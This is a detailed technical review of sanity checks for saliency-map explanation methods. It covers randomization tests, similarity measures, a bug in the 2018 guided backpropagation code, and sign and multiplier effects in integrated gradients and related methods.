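There are two ways to scale a map to that range, and later papers disagree about which one the 2018 procedure used. Binder and colleagues say it divides by the largest absolute score, while Hedström and colleagues say it uses the minimum and maximum. Division keeps zero in place, but stretching a map so that its lowest score becomes −1 and its highest becomes 1 moves zero, which matters when absolute values are taken. In the five-pixel example, stretching turns the original score of 0.1 into 0 and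 lowers the absolute Spearman correlation from 1.0 to 0.5.

Binder and colleagues object to both versions because extreme values are unstable. The largest of $n$ draws from a normal distribution tends to grow with $n$, while the average converges. A single pixel can therefore set the scale of a whole map. Suppose the maximum score in a map of 224 by 224 pixels is 0.9, and then one pixel jumps to 9. Dividing by the maximum now makes every other score ten times smaller than before.

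They suggest dividing by the root of the average second moment instead:

$$\tilde{A}_{h,w} = \frac{A_{h,w}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h',w'} A_{h',w'}^2}}$$

Here $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the map. After the division, the average squared score is 1, and the original five-pixel map becomes (1.59, −1.24, 0.88, −0.35, 0.18). In the example with the outlier, the divisor grows by only about 0.3 percent. Binder and colleagues preferred this divisor to the standard deviation, which measures distances from the map's mean, because a score of zero means no contribution, whereas the mean of a saliency map has no particular meaning.

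The new scores have no fixed range, so they are unsuitable for display, and using them with SSIM requires choosing a value for $L$. Rank correlation is the same under either kind of division. Binder and colleagues also tried the mean squared difference between maps normalized this way. This difference is 0 for identical maps and about 2 for unrelated maps whose average score is near zero. For the five pixels, it is 2.21 with signs and 0.01 without them.

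### The zero point and the missing threshold

A similarity of 0.3 means little unless one knows what unrelated maps would score. Adebayo and colleagues therefore compared real maps for 50 ImageNet images with random noise, and also compared pairs of noise images. The averages were:

| Pair | Signed Spearman | Absolute Spearman | HOG | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map and Gaussian noise | −0.00049 | 0.00032 | −0.0016 | 0.00027 |
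| Integrated gradients and Gaussian noise | 0.00084 | 0.00059 | 0.0048 | 0.00018 |
| Gradient times input and Gaussian noise | 0.00081 | 0.00099 | −0.0024 | 0.00023 |
| Two Gaussian noise images | 0.00018 | 0.00043 | −0.0013 | 0.00023 |
| Two uniform noise images | 0.00016 | −0.0015 | 0.078 | 0.00076 |

Every comparison between a real map and pure noise gave a value near zero on all four measures, so a value of 0.5 after randomization reflects some actual resemblance. The only larger value in the calibration was a HOG similarity of 0.078 between two uniform noise images, which the paper doesn't explain.

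Comparing a saliency map with random noise doesn't establish how much resemblance to expect between two maps of the same image. Both maps come from the same pixels and the same architecture, and the layers that are still trained may respond to the same parts of the image. Noise also differs from saliency maps in ways that affect SSIM. It varies strongly in every window, while many saliency maps have large areas near zero, which raise the SSIM of any two such maps. A closer reference would be the similarity between a method's maps of the same image for two independently randomized networks, which would show how much resemblance the image and the architecture produce without learned weights.

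The calibration also doesn't set how low the similarity must fall for a method to pass. Hedström and colleagues require only that it be much less than 1. Binder and colleagues would use the similarity only to decide whether randomization has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass, because noise in a map also lowers it. Without a cut-off, this yes-or-no reading is lenient. Hedström and colleagues found at least some change in the maps of every method they tested and concluded that all of them pass, including guided backpropagation, which had failed in the 2018 paper.

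The choice of threshold matters little when similarity is very high or very low. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), Zimmermann and Loho randomized the last three feed-forward layers of VGG-16 and found that maps from the SplitLRP method kept a HOG similarity of about 0.99 and a signed Spearman correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. Any plausible threshold would classify these maps as insensitive to those layers.

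Intermediate values are harder to judge. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) compared the masks that its method, SEAMS, produced for 100 ImageNet images before and after full randomization. The Pearson correlation was 0.278 and the cosine similarity was 0.357. The overlap, which is the area selected in both masks divided by the area selected in either, was 0.042. The paper calls all three values low without stating what would have counted as high. The overlap is clearly low, but the cosine similarity is harder to interpret because two masks without negative values usually have a positive cosine similarity even if they are unrelated.

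### Reading the curves

Papers usually plot similarity against the layers randomized so far. In the 2018 figures, the horizontal axis runs from the output layer towards the input, and a dashed vertical line marks where randomization begins. Each point gives the similarity to the original map once the cascade has reached that layer.

The curve drops just after the dashed line if randomizing the top layers changes the map, and near the end if randomizing the bottom layers does. If the curve never drops, the map barely depends on the weights, at least by that measure. In independent randomization, each point shows the effect of randomizing one layer alone, so a line between the points has no meaning.

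Hedström and colleagues sometimes reduce a curve to the area under it and treat a smaller area as greater sensitivity to the weights. The area does not show where the curve drops. A curve that falls to 0.5 at once and stays there has the same area as one that stays at 1 for half the layers and then falls to 0, but only the second shows that the method does not use the upper half of the network.

Curves can also overlap. In the 2018 plot of signed rank correlation for Inception v3, the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients coincide. In the SSIM plot, Grad-CAM is at the top with guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM. Yet the paper concludes that Grad-CAM passes the test and the other two fail, so readers can't infer its verdicts from the height of the curves in any one plot.

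Averaging signed correlations can be misleading. If redrawing the weights reverses every sign in the maps for half the images and leaves the other maps unchanged, the correlations are −1 and 1, and their average is 0. That is about the average you would get if the maps had become unrelated to the originals. Plotting the spread as well as the mean distinguishes the two cases. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, drew box plots of the SSIM from ten random draws at each step.

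Their results for integrated gradients on an Inception network also show why one should plot more than one measure. They tested the method with and without its final multiplication by the input. The Spearman correlation of both versions fell to about zero once the last layer was randomized and stayed there, but the SSIM was about twice as high with the multiplication as without it.

### Why pictures alone mislead

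A saliency map can use one color, with brightness showing the absolute score, or two colors that separate positive from negative scores. The two five-pixel maps would look almost the same in the one-color display, but pixels 1 and 4 would change color in the two-color display.

Adebayo and colleagues found the same thing in real maps. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, they could still make out a bird after re-initializing several blocks of Inception v3. The absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG similarity reflected this resemblance to the original maps, but the signed rank correlation went to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, a change that isn't visible in the one-color pictures.

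Viewers can also fail to notice that a map has stayed the same. Gradient maps tend to look grainy, and it is hard to tell by eye whether two grainy images have the same pattern. Kokhlikyan and colleagues call visual evaluation subjective and misleading, so they computed similarity scores.

These measures don't entirely replace looking at the maps, because none of them reproduces human perception, as Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge. If people will see a method's maps only in one color, they would see much the same bird whether the network was trained or random, even if the signed correlation between the maps is zero.

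## Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM: the reported failures

Adebayo and colleagues reported that guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed the test. They described both methods' maps as unchanged or almost unchanged on every network, whether they randomized the layers in cascade or one at a time. A bug in their code caused part of this result. With correct code, the guided backpropagation map still doesn't change when the top layers are randomized, but it does change once the lower convolutional layers are randomized. The 2018 figures are no longer evidence that guided Grad-CAM either passes or fails.

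Adebayo and colleagues made two guided backpropagation maps of a bone X-ray, one with an Inception v4 network trained to estimate children's ages and one with a fully randomized version of that network, and found the maps virtually indistinguishable. Someone who used the first map to find out which bones the trained network relied on would have got the same answer from the randomized network, which couldn't estimate age. But this was a single image, and they compared the maps by eye.

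### A bug in the 2018 code

The NeurIPS reviewer who asked Adebayo and colleagues about initialization also noticed that the guided Grad-CAM maps in the submitted figures looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the guided backpropagation maps beside them. Guided Grad-CAM is the product of the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps, so it has to be zero wherever Grad-CAM is zero. In one figure, however, the Grad-CAM map was zero in the top left corner and the guided Grad-CAM map was not. The reviewer also asked whether guided backpropagation was implemented correctly, because the draft described the method as setting activations to zero, when it sets gradients to zero.

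Adebayo and colleagues reported that guided Grad-CAM failed the test but Grad-CAM passed. These results were hard to reconcile because guided Grad-CAM multiplies guided backpropagation scores by Grad-CAM weights. If the guided backpropagation scores stay the same, the product can stay the same only if the Grad-CAM map does too. Suppose two pixels both have a guided backpropagation score of 0.5, and Grad-CAM gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Their guided Grad-CAM scores are 0.45 and 0.05. If randomization changes only the Grad-CAM weights, to 0.2 and 0.8, the guided Grad-CAM scores become 0.10 and 0.40, and the order of the two pixels reverses.

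Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, repeated the test with a different implementation and got different maps for guided backpropagation. They then confirmed a bug in the 2018 code that had kept the maps of both guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM identical when the randomization reached the early layers. Their footnote describes this effect but doesn't identify the faulty lines of code.

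An unchanging guided backpropagation map would not fully explain what the reviewer saw, because its product with a changing Grad-CAM map would still change. The reviewer thought the separate Grad-CAM maps looked correct. This suggests a second fault, perhaps that the code never multiplied the two maps.

In November 2020, Adebayo and colleagues posted a revision of the paper with new guided backpropagation experiments. They gave the bug as the reason and wrote that the results and conclusions remained the same. Their conclusion that guided backpropagation fails can still stand, because a map that ignores the top layers fails the test. But the claim that the map hardly changes at any stage is wrong, as acknowledged in the correction published with their code.

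### What remains of the failure of guided backpropagation

Sixt and colleagues ran the top-down cascade on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, with 200 ImageNet validation images for each. Randomizing the top layer of VGG-16 did not change the guided backpropagation maps.

By SSIM, the methods fell into two groups. In the first, SSIM stayed close to 1 even after some of the convolutional layers were randomized, while the maps in the second group changed. The same split appeared when the maps explained a randomly chosen class instead of the true one, with the weights unchanged. SSIM was then very close to 1 in the first group and between 0.4 and 0.8 in the second. Shared blank areas can inflate SSIM, but both groups were tested on the same images, and the difference between them is large.

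More methods failed the test than the 2018 paper had suggested. The failures included RectGrad, PatternAttribution, deep Taylor decomposition, excitation backpropagation and the common variants of LRP, which all replace the ordinary gradient rule with their own. Of the methods with modified rules that Sixt and colleagues tested, only DeepLIFT passed. It propagates differences between the activations for the image and for a reference input.

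An earlier experiment is consistent with this and shows more clearly where the map starts to change. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) loaded the trained weights of VGG-16 up to a certain layer and left the layers above it random, as in a step of the cascade. When only the layers above the first convolution in the last of the five blocks were random, the guided backpropagation map looked almost the same as for the fully trained network. As they left more of the lower layers random, more of the background appeared in the map.

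They also randomized single layers. A random first layer made the map blurry. With a random layer in the third block, the map was sharp but included much of the background. With a random layer in the fifth block, the map was sharp and the background was gone, as in the trained network. These are judgments by eye on a few pictures, mostly of one tabby cat, but the experiment did not depend on the code with the bug.

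Nie and colleagues' pictures also cast doubt on the X-ray example. With a fully random VGG-16, guided backpropagation reproduced every fine detail of the photograph, whereas with the trained network it left out large parts of it. Trained and fully random networks should therefore give visibly different maps, at least for photographs. The difference could be smaller for an X-ray, which has a plain background. But the bug would have hidden a difference between the two networks the example compares, so the example is weak evidence unless someone repeats it with correct code.

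A simpler experiment, which needs no random weights, supports the finding for the top layer. Each class has its own weights in the top layer, so explaining a different class amounts to replacing one set of top weights with another. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, Nie and colleagues chose two classes at random and measured the distance between their maps. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation, in both a trained and a random VGG-16. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, while the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

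Guided backpropagation still fails the test at the top of the network after the correction. Three groups found this failure, using different code and several architectures. However, the claim that the map is entirely independent of the weights no longer holds.

### Why the map ignores the top weights

Take a network with one hidden layer, no biases and the input $x = (1, 0)$. A hidden unit is active only if its weight vector has a positive dot product with the input, so the weight vectors of all active units lean towards the input. Suppose that four units are active, with weight vectors $(0.8, 0.6)$, $(0.8, -0.6)$, $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$, and that their top weights are $2, -1, -2, 1$. The gradient adds the four vectors with these coefficients. The positive and negative terms largely cancel, and the result is $(0.2, -0.6)$, which points mostly sideways. Guided backpropagation drops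 the second and third units, because the signals that return to them are negative. It adds what is left, $2 \cdot (0.8, 0.6) + (0.6, -0.8) = (2.2, 0.4)$, which points almost the same way as the input. Now let random top weights, $-1, 2, 1, -2$, replace the old ones:

| Top weights | Gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| 2, −1, −2, 1 | (0.2, −0.6) | (2.2, 0.4) |
| −1, 2, 1, −2 | (0.2, 0.6) | (2.2, −0.4) |
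| Cosine similarity of the two maps | −0.80 | 0.94 |

The guided backpropagation map hardly changes even though different units contribute to it. Any other selection of active units would also produce a map with a positive dot product with the input, because the map is a sum, with non-negative coefficients, of vectors that each have a positive dot product with the input.

With only four units, this needs some luck. If only the first and third units had positive top weights, both equal to 1, the map would be $(1.4, 1.4)$, which is 45 degrees away from the input. With many units, such imbalances average out. Nie and colleagues proved this for a network with one convolutional layer whose weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $c$. Leaving out the convolution, guided backpropagation gives the same sum over active units as the gradient, but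 with $\max(v_k, 0)$ in place of each top weight $v_k$:

$$E_{\text{GBP}} = \sum_{k:\, w_k \cdot x > 0} \max(v_k, 0)\, w_k$$

The top weights are independent of the hidden weights, so the average contribution of a unit to the guided backpropagation map is a product of two averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(v, 0)] \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[w\, \mathbf{1}[w \cdot x > 0]\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \cdot \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert} = \frac{c^2}{2\pi} \frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

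This is a multiple of the input. For the gradient, the first factor is $\mathbb{E}[v] = 0$, so the map has no systematic part and is just noise. With $N$ units, the systematic part of the guided backpropagation map grows in proportion to $N$, while the noise grows in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$.

In a convolutional layer, the same calculation applies to each small patch of the image, so a moderate number of filters is enough. The number needed grows with the number of inputs to each filter. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels and three colour channels, which have 27 inputs, Nie and colleagues estimate that at most around a thousand filters are needed to keep the error below 0.1. A fully connected layer needs far more units because each unit takes the whole image as input. In their experiments, a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units gave only noise, and even 70,000 units on a smaller image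 did not match a convolutional layer with 64 filters.

The theory therefore gives less support to the reported failure on the MLP than to the failures on convolutional networks. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and the first layer of the 2018 MLP has 2,500 units. By the same estimate, that layer would need about 29 times as many units as the convolutional case has filters, so the map from a fully random MLP should resemble the digit only roughly.

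Adebayo and colleagues offered a different explanation, based on a network with a single 3 by 3 filter followed by a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the surrounding nine positions are active. In a uniform region, either all of them are active or none is, so the gradient is constant. The pattern changes near an edge, which makes the edge visible in the map. The reviewer found this argument loose and was not convinced that edges had to appear.

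This argument is about the gradient, so it also can't explain why guided backpropagation fails the test while the gradient passes. In this network, the sum gives every position a top weight of 1, so no negative signal returns to the ReLU and guided backpropagation has nothing to remove. The two methods therefore produce the same map. Their maps differ only when the top weights have mixed signs, as they do in real classifiers.

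### From one random layer to a trained network

The calculation above assumes one hidden layer and random weights, but the failure that remained after the correction occurs in deep networks whose lower layers keep their learned weights. Nie and colleagues extended the result to deep random networks by treating the signals that arrive at the first layer as independent random numbers with mean zero. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, point out that assuming independence is a problem because, once guided backpropagation has passed through the upper layers, the returning signal resembles the activations it meets, so one can no longer multiply the two averages.

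They argue that this dependence makes the effect stronger. Suppose that the returning signal is proportional to the activations, and that the weight vectors of the units are orthogonal and have length 1. The map is then proportional to

$$\sum_{k:\, w_k \cdot x > 0} (w_k \cdot x)\, w_k$$

which is the projection of the input onto the directions of the active units. In other words, it is the part of the input that these units can represent. Zheng and colleagues prove that under these conditions the map resembles the input at least as closely as it would with independent coefficients. The resemblance can thus pass from layer to layer on the way down. They tested this on VGG-16 by starting with ordinary gradients and switching to the guided rule one layer at a time from the top. The cosine similarity between the map and the input tended to rise as more layers used the guided rule, and it was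 higher for the random network than for the trained one.

The similarity is lower in the trained network, as expected, because a trained VGG-16 meets the conditions less well. Its units' weight vectors are further from orthogonal and vary more in length. Training also makes the units selective. The first-layer filters, for example, respond mostly to edges, so patches without edges activate few units and drop out of the map. The map of a trained network therefore looks like an outline of the object rather than a copy of the photograph, and this filtering depends on the learned weights of the convolutional layers.

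To explain why the dense layers make no difference to the map, Nie and colleagues compared the weights of two units in the first dense layer of the trained VGG-16 and found that their histograms were nearly identical. They concluded that all units in this layer send almost the same map down to the input, so any non-negative combination of them gives that map too. This argument is approximate rather than a proof, because two units can have the same histogram of weights but attach those weights to different features. The conclusion also requires the weights to be spread over the features much as random draws would be. The experiment in which random dense layers left the map unchanged is better evidence for it.

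Sixt and colleagues proved a related result for methods such as deep Taylor decomposition, whose backward pass multiplies the signal by one matrix of non-negative numbers after another. Each multiplication brings different signals closer to the same direction. If the matrix is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

the signals $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ become $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$, then $(5, 4)$ and $(4, 5)$, then $(14, 13)$ and $(13, 14)$. Their cosine similarity goes from 0 to 0.8, 0.976 and 0.997. After enough layers, the top of the network can change only the overall size or sign of the map.

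The theorem doesn't cover guided backpropagation, because its matrices contain negative numbers and its extra ReLU makes the backward pass non-linear. Sixt and colleagues refer to Nie and colleagues' analysis for that method. They also measured the effect directly by sending pairs of random signals down from the top layer. The two signals reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 for every method with a modified rule except DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule, which is close to gradient times input.

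According to Zheng and colleagues, the maps are insensitive to randomizing the upper weights, but not to every change in them. When the researchers instead deleted most of the weights, keeping 0.25 percent of the inputs in a dense layer and only the first row and column of each convolutional kernel, the maps lost much of their content. This fits the averaging argument, because 0.25 percent of 4,096 inputs is about ten, too few for imbalances to average out. The insensitivity to randomization is still a failure, because randomizing the top layers is enough to reduce the classifier to guessing.

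The distribution of the random weights also affects the maps somewhat. Zheng and colleagues' proof requires only that the weight vectors point in all directions equally often, a weaker condition than the normal distribution Nie and colleagues assumed. Drawing each weight uniformly between −1 and 1 violates this condition, since the vectors then favour the diagonals. On VGG-16, maps made with such weights still showed the image, but with distorted colours and a clearly lower similarity to the input. Adebayo and colleagues reported the same results for normal and uniform draws. The two findings are compatible if the only question is whether a map passes or fails, but anyone reporting a similarity score for guided backpropagation should say which distribution the weights came from.

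Binder and colleagues' explanation, that strongly activated features keep dominating the output after randomization, seems to play a smaller part for these methods. Zheng and colleagues sent signals down from only the strongest 10 percent of the active units in a layer, and then from only the weakest 10 percent. The two maps differed noticeably when the signals started in the lower layers, but hardly at all when they started in the upper layers, so there the map looks the same even without the strong activations. This experiment is about how the map arises, and it doesn't settle whether strong features also dominate the output of the partly random network. Binder and colleagues' claim that a faithful map should stay similar depends on that dominance.

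### What remains of the failure of guided Grad-CAM

The mechanism accounts for only one of the two factors in guided Grad-CAM. When the top layers are random, the guided backpropagation factor stays nearly the same, so any change in the product must come from Grad-CAM. If Grad-CAM changes, as Adebayo and colleagues reported, guided Grad-CAM must change too. Their finding that it hardly changed is therefore most likely due to faulty code. Sixt and colleagues' re-test does not include guided Grad-CAM, and a corrected implementation could pass or fail the test, depending on how one measures the change.

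Grad-CAM produces a coarse map with no negative values, and its enlarged version varies slowly across the image. Multiplying the guided backpropagation map by it brightens some regions, darkens others, and removes those where Grad-CAM is zero. In the regions that remain, the edges keep their directions and the scores keep their signs. HOG similarity and the signed rank correlation could therefore stay well above zero even if the highlighted region moved from one side of the image to the other. A viewer who looks at brightness would notice the change at once, but one who looks at outlines would see much the same lines as before.

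The fine detail in a guided Grad-CAM map comes from guided backpropagation, the factor that is insensitive to the top layers, so the detail can't show which edges inside a region mattered to the class. Anyone who tests guided Grad-CAM should randomize the network once, save both factors and their product, and report the similarity of all three. This would reveal a missing multiplication and show whether a change in the product comes from the region or the detail.

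## Integrated gradients and gradient times input: a verdict that depends on sign

Integrated gradients and gradient times input pass or fail the test depending on whether one keeps the signs of their scores. Adebayo and colleagues could still make out a junco, a small songbird, in both methods' maps during the cascade on Inception v3. Of their four measures, only the signed Spearman correlation fell to about zero almost at once. Randomizing one layer at a time also left the structure of the input visible.

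### Why the outline survives

Both methods multiply the input by a factor that comes from the network. For gradient times input, the factor is the gradient. For integrated gradients, it is the average gradient along the path from the baseline $\bar{x}$, and the multiplier is $x - \bar{x}$. In a linear model $f(x) = w \cdot x$, the gradient is $w$ everywhere on the path, so

$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x - \bar{x}) \odot \int_0^1 w \, d\alpha = (x - \bar{x}) \odot w$$

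The mistaken factor of one half in the 2018 paper comes from differentiating $f(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x}))$ with respect to $x$. The chain rule then introduces a factor of $\alpha$, whose integral from 0 to 1 is one half. The definition of integrated gradients uses the gradient of $f$ at each point on the path, without that factor.

Randomization replaces $w$ and leaves the multiplier alone. Take six pixels $x$, and let $u$ and $v$ be the factors from the trained and the random network:

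| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| $u$ | 0.5 | −1.0 | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0.9 | −0.7 |
| $v$ | 0.8 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −1.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| $x \odot u$ | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | −0.32 | 0.72 | −0.70 |
| $x \odot v$ | 0 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.44 | 0.48 | 0.90 |

The absolute rank correlation of the two products is 0.94, because dark pixels get small scores and bright pixels get large ones in both. This similarity doesn't come from the sizes of the factors $u$ and $v$, whose absolute rank correlation is −0.71. The signed correlation of the products is −0.06.

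The same happens in large images. Suppose that all the entries of $u$ and $v$ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. The signed products are then uncorrelated, while the Pearson correlation of their absolute values is

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(|x|)}{\frac{\pi}{2}\,\mathrm{mean}(x^2) - \mathrm{mean}(|x|)^2}$$

with the variance and the means taken over the pixels. If all pixels are equally bright, $r$ is 0. If their brightness is spread evenly between 0 and 1, $r$ is 0.30. If a fifth of the pixels are white and the rest black, it is 0.58, and it can never exceed $2/\pi$, or about 0.64. So the more the pixel values vary in size, the more of the image shows through.

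Adebayo and colleagues tested this explanation without a network. They multiplied ImageNet images by pairs of random vectors, drawn from truncated normal and uniform distributions, and compared the products using all their measures. The input dominated the products even when the random vectors changed drastically. They concluded that when gradients look noisy, as they tend to, methods that multiply them by the input could mostly return the input. This conclusion holds for the sizes of the scores but not their signs, which come from the network wherever the pixel values are positive.

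The 2018 paper computed SSIM on signed maps, where the products are uncorrelated, so the SSIM results need a further explanation. Both maps are nearly blank where the multiplier is close to zero, which raises their SSIM score.

The preprocessing and the baseline determine which pixels count as dark. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, gradient times input gives mid-gray a score of zero, and the darkest and brightest regions both get large multipliers. Integrated gradients gives a score of zero to any region that matches the baseline, so a white baseline would emphasize the black parts of an image.

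### How much a signed correlation of zero proves

For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the signed correlation averages zero over many random draws at every step of the cascade, even if the map keeps its pattern exactly. The logit is a linear function of the top layer's weights, and so are its gradient and both maps. Reversing the sign of every top weight therefore reverses every score. If the random weights come from a distribution that is symmetric about zero, a draw and its negative are equally likely, and their maps have correlations $\rho$ and $-\rho$ with the original, which cancel on average.

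In the toy network from earlier, the learned top weights $(1, -1, 2)$ give a gradient of $(3, -3)$ at the input $(2, 1)$, so gradient times input is $(6, -3)$. The weights $(-1, 1, -2)$ give $(-6, 3)$, the same pattern with opposite signs. The signed correlation between the two maps is −1, so the maps are still strongly related.

One therefore has to look at single draws. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found near-zero signed correlations on their Inception network. They also plotted the spread of ten draws at each step, which was smaller than in their text experiments. This makes their result better evidence that randomization really scrambles the signs of image maps than an average alone would be.

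### The dispute over MNIST

Adebayo and colleagues had drawn a harsher conclusion about integrated gradients in the workshop paper. They reported that the rank correlation on Inception v3 fell at first, then stayed remarkably consistent while they randomized the middle layers, and that results for the MNIST networks were similar. They computed these correlations from absolute attribution values.

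Sundararajan and Taly replied with an experiment on 50 random MNIST images, using a convolutional network and a black baseline. Nearly 80 percent of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. Integrated gradients gives every pixel that matches the baseline a score of exactly zero, whatever the weights, so the maps of any two networks share these zeros. When the scores are converted to absolute values, the shared zeros tie for the lowest rank in both maps, which raises the rank correlation. In a simulation with two positive random vectors, setting the same half of the entries to zero in both was enough to raise the rank correlation above 0.8.

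A short calculation gives the same result. Let $q$ be the share of entries that are zero in both vectors, and let the other entries be positive and independent. For long vectors, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{3q}{3q + (1-q)^2}$$

This is 0.86 for $q = 0.5$ and 0.98 for $q = 0.8$. On MNIST, we should therefore expect an absolute correlation of nearly 1 from two unrelated networks.

To remove this effect, Sundararajan and Taly kept the absolute values but computed the correlation only over pixels that are not black. The correlation dropped sharply when they randomized the output layer, then leveled off at about 0.4. They attributed the remaining similarity to the multiplier, because the non-black pixels also differ in brightness. Two maps made by multiplying the image by random vectors had about the same correlation over non-black pixels, averaging 0.424 (99 percent confidence interval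 0.413 to 0.437).

This comparison is a better baseline for the absolute correlation than random noise, which doesn't share a multiplier with the map. A correlation of 0.4 on non-black pixels means that the two maps are no more alike than multiplying by the same image would make them, so the trained network's factor is no longer measurable in the ranking.

Keeping the signs reduced the correlation over all pixels, including black ones, to 0.0. The reply's abstract says that the maps are uncorrelated after accounting for both the signs and the shared zeros, but in this experiment keeping the signs was enough. If about half of the other scores are negative, the shared zeros fall in the middle of the ranking and don't affect the correlation. If nearly all the scores in both maps were positive, the shared zeros would rank last in both and raise the correlation. Someone testing on images with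 large black areas should therefore leave out the shared zeros even when comparing signed scores.

Sundararajan and Taly also drew the maps with positive and negative scores in separate color channels. As they randomized the network, the scores for parts of a handwritten 8 switched from positive to negative. The trained network's map seemed to highlight whole strokes, while the maps of the randomized networks looked disjointed.

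Their pictures also lose the overall size of the scores, because they stretched each map to the full range of brightness, so they printed the sum of the scores below each picture. By completeness, this sum approximately equals the difference between the logits for the image and for the black baseline. It approached zero as more layers were randomized. This trend is weaker evidence than the changes of sign, because they drew the new weights with a standard deviation of 0.01, as in the workshop paper, and weights that small shrink the logits of any network. With larger random weights, the sum could be far from zero.

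Sundararajan and Taly claimed only that the workshop paper did not seem to show that saliency maps are untrustworthy. They tested one method on one data set, although they thought the same problems probably affected other methods and tasks. The shared zeros matter less for photographs, which rarely have so many pixels equal to the baseline, but the effect of the multiplier remains. Sundararajan and Taly also agreed that people look at the pictures rather than the numbers, and that the pictures needed further work.

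Adebayo and colleagues later added a note to the workshop paper stating that *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* addresses these concerns. *Sanity Checks* reports both rank correlations and attributes the gap between them to the multiplication by the input. It does not use the correlation over non-black pixels, so the absolute curves for integrated gradients and gradient times input on MNIST and Fashion MNIST still include the shared zeros. A high value on those curves therefore gives almost no information about the network.

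### DeepLIFT and epsilon-LRP

DeepLIFT and epsilon-LRP have the same problem because they are equivalent to gradient times input in some networks. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof by Ancona and co-authors that all three methods give identical maps in ReLU networks without biases, if DeepLIFT uses the "Rescale" rule and a reference input of zero.

Epsilon-LRP is the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation. Let $a_i$ be the activation of a unit, $w_{ij}$ the weight from it to unit $j$ in the layer above, and $z_j = \sum_i a_i w_{ij}$ the total that unit $j$ receives. Unit $j$ passes its relevance $R_j$ down in proportion to each contribution:

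$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and we can leave it out here. Suppose the relevance of each upper unit is its activation times its gradient, $R_j = a_j g_j$. For an active ReLU unit without a bias, $a_j = z_j$, so the fraction $R_j / z_j$ is $g_j$. An inactive unit has zero relevance. The unit below therefore receives $a_i$ times the sum of $w_{ij} g_j$ over the active units, which is its activation times its gradient. Repeating this down to the input gives $x \odot \partial S / \partial x$.

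In the toy network, the three hidden units have activations 2, 1 and 1 and top weights 1, −1 and 2, so their relevances are 2, −1 and 2. The first unit takes input only from the first pixel, so that pixel gets all of its relevance, and the second unit's relevance goes to the second pixel, its only input. The third unit receives 2 from the first pixel and −1 from the second, so its relevance of 2 splits into 4 and −2. The pixel totals are $(6, -3)$, the same as for gradient times input.

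DeepLIFT works with differences from a reference. If the reference input is zero and the network has no biases, every reference activation is zero, so each difference is the activation itself. The Rescale rule multiplies by the ratio of a ReLU's output difference to its input difference. Here that ratio is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one, the same as the ReLU's derivative.

The appendix to the 2018 paper shows the cascade on MNIST for DeepLIFT and epsilon-LRP, again with separate curves for absolute and signed rank correlations. Adebayo and colleagues group both methods with integrated gradients as approximations of the product of input and gradient. MNIST's black background has the same effect on both methods, because they give any pixel with value 0 a score of zero when the reference is also zero, so a high absolute correlation would be no more informative for them than for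 integrated gradients.

Most real networks have biases, so the maps are usually similar rather than identical. Epsilon-LRP still multiplies by the pixel value in its last step, and DeepLIFT multiplies by the difference from the reference. Sixt and colleagues later found that DeepLIFT passes the test. Their finding is compatible with this multiplication, because a map can change a great deal and still keep some resemblance to the image.

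### Removing the multiplier

If the multiplier causes the resemblance, removing it should eliminate the resemblance. Kokhlikyan and colleagues call a method with the multiplier global and one without it local. On their Inception network, the local maps of integrated gradients looked random from the third step of the cascade, but the global maps did not. The SSIM gap between the two versions described earlier also appeared in an average over ten images.

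They repeated the cascade with local versions of DeepLIFT, gradient SHAP and several related methods. The maps from DeepLIFT and from all the methods that leave the backward pass unmodified changed clearly.

Removing the multiplier also changes what the map measures. In the linear model, the local map gives $w_i$, the effect of a unit change in pixel $i$, instead of the pixel's contribution to the output. A pixel that equals the baseline contributes nothing in either the trained or the random network. A correct contribution map is therefore zero at that pixel for both networks, so some similarity between their absolute maps is not a fault in the method. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing the maps with and without the multiplier to see how much of a map's appearance comes from the input image.

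They also tested BERT, a language model, after fine-tuning it to classify movie reviews as positive or negative. BERT turns each token (a word or part of a word) into an embedding, a long vector of numbers. Integrated gradients scores every number in the vector, and they added these scores to get one score per token. After randomization, both the local and the global maps looked arbitrary, and the median cosine similarity to the original maps was near zero. They concluded that saliency maps are more sensitive to randomization for text than for images.

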